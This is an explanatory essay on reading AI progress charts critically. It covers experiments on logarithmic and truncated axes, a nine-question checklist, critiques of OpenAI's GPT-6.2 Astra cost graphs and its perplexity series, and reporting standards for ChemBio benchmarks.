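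Logarithmic charts have also helped readers. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports that people predicted exponential growth better with a logarithmic axis, at growth rates of around 31 per cent, because they could extend a straight line by eye. Changing the range of the vertical axis did not affect their predictions. This conflicts less with Romano and colleagues' result than it seems to, because American deaths were no longer growing exponentially by mid-April 2020, so readers of the logarithmic chart had to extend a bending curve. METR's points lie closer to a straight line, so the experiment that favoured logarithmic charts is a better guide to how people would extend them, though not to whether the trend will continue.

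Truncated axes have a more consistent effect. Yang, Vargas Restrepo and colleagues (2021), in *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers*, ran five studies and found that 83.5 per cent of participants judged differences between bars to be larger when the axis did not start at zero. The effect persisted after the researchers explained it, and doctoral students in quantitative subjects also showed it. A warning beside a launch chart is therefore unlikely to undo the impression the bars make.

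None of these experiments used a chart of AI progress. Their findings on how people judge the heights of bars and lines are fairly safe to apply to AI charts, because those judgments don't depend much on what the chart represents. The findings on attitudes are less safe to apply, since most people know far less about time horizons than they knew about Covid in 2020. The experiments also didn't test a logarithmic cost axis, and the evidence that people misread charts with a logarithmic x-axis is mainly Ord's observation of how people reacted to o1 and o3.

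Drawing the axes well would not prevent most misleading uses of charts. *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks* (Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues, 2023) examined Twitter posts containing Covid charts and found that they misled more often by drawing faulty conclusions from accurately plotted data than by breaking design rules. Some posts, for example, chose a convenient period or treated a coincidence as cause and effect. The o3 chart broke no design rule either. It labelled its cost axis and marked the o3 results as "tuned", but people still read a thousandfold difference in cost as a few months of progress.

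## Questions to ask of any progress chart

A reader can use nine questions to find most of the common faults in a chart and its caption. They can answer the early ones from the text around the chart, but they need the chart's data for the later ones.

1. Who made the chart, and for what purpose? A company selling a model will lead with the tests it wins, and an investor may own part of the companies on its slides. The publisher's name and the surrounding text usually reveal such an interest, though a funder can stay hidden, as OpenAI did at first with FrontierMath. A motive is only a reason to keep checking.

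2. What does one unit mean? Readers tend to treat a point on any scale as a fixed amount of ability. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* gives an example from rating systems based on wins. If a person's chance of beating a rival on a maths test rises from 50 per cent to 73 and then 88, the rating goes up by two equal steps, but that doesn't mean the person has gained two equal amounts of mathematical ability. The benchmark's own paper should explain what earns a point and whether unfinished work counts.

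3. Which tests and models are missing? This question can expose an outdated rival, a test that a company dropped after a bad result, or a variant that nobody can buy, as with Llama 4. The places to look are the company's previous launch post, its rivals' posts and an independent leaderboard.

4. Were the conditions and the cost equal? Footnotes should name the harness, the number of attempts and the reasoning setting. ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which TheZvi reproduces, show how much a harness can matter. The model scored 70.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 for $24,200 under the standard harness, and 100 per cent for $4,100 under the one with OpenAI's own context management.

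5. Why do the dates start and end where they do? A convenient window can turn an ordinary year into a surge or a stall. If the maker has published the data, moving the start by a year or removing the newest model takes a few minutes in a spreadsheet. The start date alone can more than halve METR's doubling time.

6. What would the other scale show? Redrawing a linear chart on a logarithmic axis, or the reverse, shows whether a bend or a huge gap comes from the axis. On bar charts, the first thing to check is whether the axis starts at zero.

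7. How wide is the uncertainty? Without intervals, close rankings look firmer than they are. If the maker gives none, the number of tasks allows a rough estimate. On a pass-or-fail test with n separate tasks, the standard error of a score is at most 50/√n percentage points, or 5 points for 100 tasks and about 2 for 500. That covers chance but not a poor choice of tasks.

8. Does a different curve fit as well? If an exponential and an S-curve both pass close to the points and separate only after the last one, the forecast comes from the choice of curve. The maker's methods section may compare several. Otherwise the reader has to fit them or find someone who has.

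9. What result would have counted against the caption? A caption that fits every possible result has no support from the one the maker got. The best answer is a prediction with a date on it from before the test, such as Schrittwieser's forecast of an eight-hour horizon by mid-2026.

### The cost graphs for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. Its launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, "at just 5% of the cost". TheZvi lists nine benchmarks in the post's graphs and finds that the Claude models often reach similar top scores at far higher prices. He also calls the graphs "somewhat selected" and the first one the most extreme.

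OpenAI was selling Astra, and it put the model's largest cost advantage, a twentyfold saving over Fable on one test, in the headline claim. On Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, OpenAI reports that Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable at about a sixth of the cost.

Readers can also ask what a chart's units measure. IBTimes UK reports that the Agents' Last Exam score gives partial credit, so 5.5 points does not mean 5.5 more finished jobs in every hundred, and that the cost is an estimate. Developers pay by the token, the short piece of text that models read and write, but many other customers pay a monthly subscription. TheZvi quotes figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that a $200 plan buys up to 17.7 times its price in Astra usage, 12.3 times in Fable and 58.6 times in Claude Opus 5.5. For a subscriber who uses the whole allowance, Astra's advantage over Fable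 is even larger than it appears on OpenAI's graph, but Opus is more than three times cheaper relative to Astra than it is at list prices.

The 5 per cent figure depends heavily on the settings. OpenAI compared Astra at its second-highest setting, "xhigh", with Fable at its highest. Artificial Analysis's page on GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, lists costs from $1.42 a task at the lowest setting to $6.24 at the highest, a factor of 4.4. If Fable's costs vary as much, the 5 per cent figure would apply only to its most expensive setting. Its cheapest setting would still cost about four and a half times as much as Astra on this exam, probably for a lower score.

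Artificial Analysis's index independently compares models across many tests. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives Fable 65 points and Astra 62, both at their highest settings. TheZvi reports a tie at 62 when Fable runs at xhigh. OpenAI deserves some credit for including this index among its graphs, since Fable leads it.

Readers can also use the same index to check OpenAI's claim about its own previous model. OpenAI says that the new Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. Mynavi News reports a 5-point gain on the index, while the cost per task fell from $6.24 to $4.00, a 36 per cent drop. The score gain is almost the same, but the saving is about half as large. For the previous pair of flagship models, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40 per cent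 of the cost, with both at maximum effort. A large saving over Claude is therefore believable, but a twentyfold one is a poor guide to what most customers should expect.

The leaderboard left nine of the exam's 122 tasks out of Fable's score because a fallback model had taken over on them. Fable would have had to average about 75 points more on those nine than on the other 113 to erase Astra's lead, so the omission probably didn't decide the order, but chance could have. Assuming that scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error of the gap is about 4.5 points. Comparing the models task by task would probably reduce that error, since both are likely to score low on the same tasks.

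The graphs have no dates or forecast, but the scale of the cost axis still matters. On a linear axis ending at Fable's maximum cost, everything as cheap as Astra falls in the first twentieth of the width. On a logarithmic axis from $1 to $100, the same twentyfold gap would fill about 65 per cent of the width.

The headline would look much weaker if Fable scored about as well at a lower setting while costing only slightly more than Astra. OpenAI or anyone else with paid access to both models could run that test. Artificial Analysis's September comparison is a better example of such a graph because it covered every effort level of GPT-6 Astra and listed the settings used for the headline scores.

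### OpenAI's perplexity series

Five days after the launch, OpenAI published a very different kind of chart, which The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) dates to 22 November. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, as a shared metric for progress.

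A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The test compares those probabilities with the tokens that actually come next:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual token)

N is the number of tokens in the test text. Lower scores are better, and a model that was always certain and always right would score 0. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model gave the right token a geometric average probability of about 37 per cent. A score of 0.91 corresponds to about 40 per cent, and 0.76 to about 47 per cent.

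OpenAI tests its base models before the later training that teaches them to reason through problems. The test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and says that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. TheZvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes a graph where scores change little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and then fall a long way by GPT-6.2.

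Pachocki wants developers to agree on perplexity limits that they won't cross until they can monitor their models better. Dramatic thresholds help that argument, but publishing the numbers also revealed OpenAI's position to its competitors, so publicity is less likely to be the only motive. He also has a good reason to start at GPT-3.5, because he considers GPT-2 and GPT-3's ability to predict code a poor guide to their general ability, given what they were trained on.

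A reader who wants a steep line will start at GPT-5.2 and quote Pachocki's phrase "a steep acceleration in 2026". In the footnote containing that phrase, he attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. The drop is therefore weak evidence that AI has begun to improve itself. It could also be a single large step from better training runs, which would be hard to distinguish from the start of a faster trend until more models are released.

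Anyone who reads the chart as showing a steep fall also has to account for the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. TheZvi reports a concern that the series may not adjust for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5 per cent fewer tokens. A model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would then score 0.96 instead of 0.91, because the same total error is divided among fewer tokens. A real improvement of that size would not show on the graph. The years before 2026 would look too flat, and the later fall would look like a sharper break from the earlier trend than it was.

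A reader who wants a flat line can end the chart at GPT-5.2 or start the axis at zero, which squeezes the whole fall from 0.99 to 0.76 into less than a quarter of the height. The problem with ending at GPT-5.2 is that base-model perplexity leaves out reasoning. METR's time horizons grew from minutes to hours between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while this line hardly moved. The problem with starting at zero is that no model can reach it, because some of the text is unpredictable. Nobody knows how much, so the table shows what share of the avoidable error each step removes under three assumed floors. For the next major capabilities, it uses the middle of the range where Pachocki expects them, 0.68 to 0.70.

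| Assumed floor | 0.99 to 0.91 (GPT-3.5 to GPT-4) | 0.91 to 0.76 | 0.76 to 0.69 (expected next) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 16% | 9% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 29% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 48% | 44% |

If the floor is zero, the next step removes a share only a little over half as large as the previous step did. If the floor is 0.6, the two shares are nearly equal. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and argues that, near the floor, smaller gains correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. That may be true, but without an estimate of the floor, a campaigner could use the same argument to call any slowdown in the line a sign of success.

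The series has other weaknesses that matter to both readers. Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape may be an artefact of measurement, according to TheZvi, who doubts that it is. TheZvi also reports that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, researchers at Google DeepMind caution that a low score does not prove accuracy. Anthropic's scores are missing, but the company was in a legally restricted period after its share offering, so their absence isn't evidence that they are bad.

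Pachocki's forecast is hard to prove wrong because he says he doesn't know what the next capabilities will be. A sharper test would be to give Microsoft's MAI-2 Base and the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol the same later training and compare them on new tasks. Microsoft has reported 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, using OpenAI's tokenizer and test text, which puts the two models close together. If perplexity captures most of what matters before later training, their results should be similar, and a large gap would count against that idea. For now, the series is decent evidence that OpenAI's base models improved quickly in 2026 at predicting code like OpenAI's own, but much weaker evidence about the speed of AI progress in general.

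### What chart makers could publish

Makers could answer most of the nine questions with one data file listing every test they ran, including those they left off the chart, with the model version, setting, harness, number of attempts, cost, score and interval. They could also name their tests before they have results. For perplexity, OpenAI could add the size of its test set and the error per byte of text. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests using error per byte to compare companies that use different tokenizers.

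McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned similar demands into a reporting standard for benchmarks that test for dangerous chemical and biological abilities, but many of its criteria would suit any benchmark. They ask for the number of questions, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and the results under other conditions. They also ask what evidence would overturn the company's conclusion, and whether the company wrote this down in advance. When a detail is too dangerous to publish, they recommend showing it to an independent body and publishing that body's statement. The same arrangement could help with commercial secrets.

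*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 23 criteria, at least one report fully met 8 and partly met another 8. None met the remaining 7, which included giving full details of how the company had prompted and equipped the model, and stating the conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong. The best-documented test in OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 in Anthropic's and 5 of 19 in Google's.

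A test's answer format can determine whether a chart shows progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, but it had asked the models to choose one correct answer. When the test's makers required every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

The companies wrote these reports before the standard existed, so the study doesn't show that they ignored it. But Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time, so others were probably worse. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a company could meet every criterion with a poor test.

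### Using the questions fairly

Probably no chart of AI progress would pass all nine questions, so anyone who dislikes a chart can find a reason to dismiss it. Witkin concludes that readers learn "almost nothing" from METR's benchmark about whether dramatic forecasts will come true, partly because its tasks are unrealistic. He accepts that METR has been open about this weakness. Counting faults this way puts open organizations at a disadvantage. METR publishes its intervals, corrections and limitations, so critics have far more to quote from it than from a company that publishes a single bar without a footnote.

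It is better to estimate how far each fault could change the result, and then check whether the caption is still true. For example, METR's horizons still grow rapidly under even the harshest reading of Witkin's objection to the human timings. Likewise, a different setting for Fable could change "5% of the cost" to 20%, but Fable would still be the more expensive model.

These questions are most useful on a chart whose message the reader already likes, because few people look hard for faults in such charts. They apply equally to whatever evidence someone relies on instead of a chart. Someone who rejects METR's trend line usually still has an opinion about how fast AI is improving, and that opinion may rest on a few weeks of using one chatbot.
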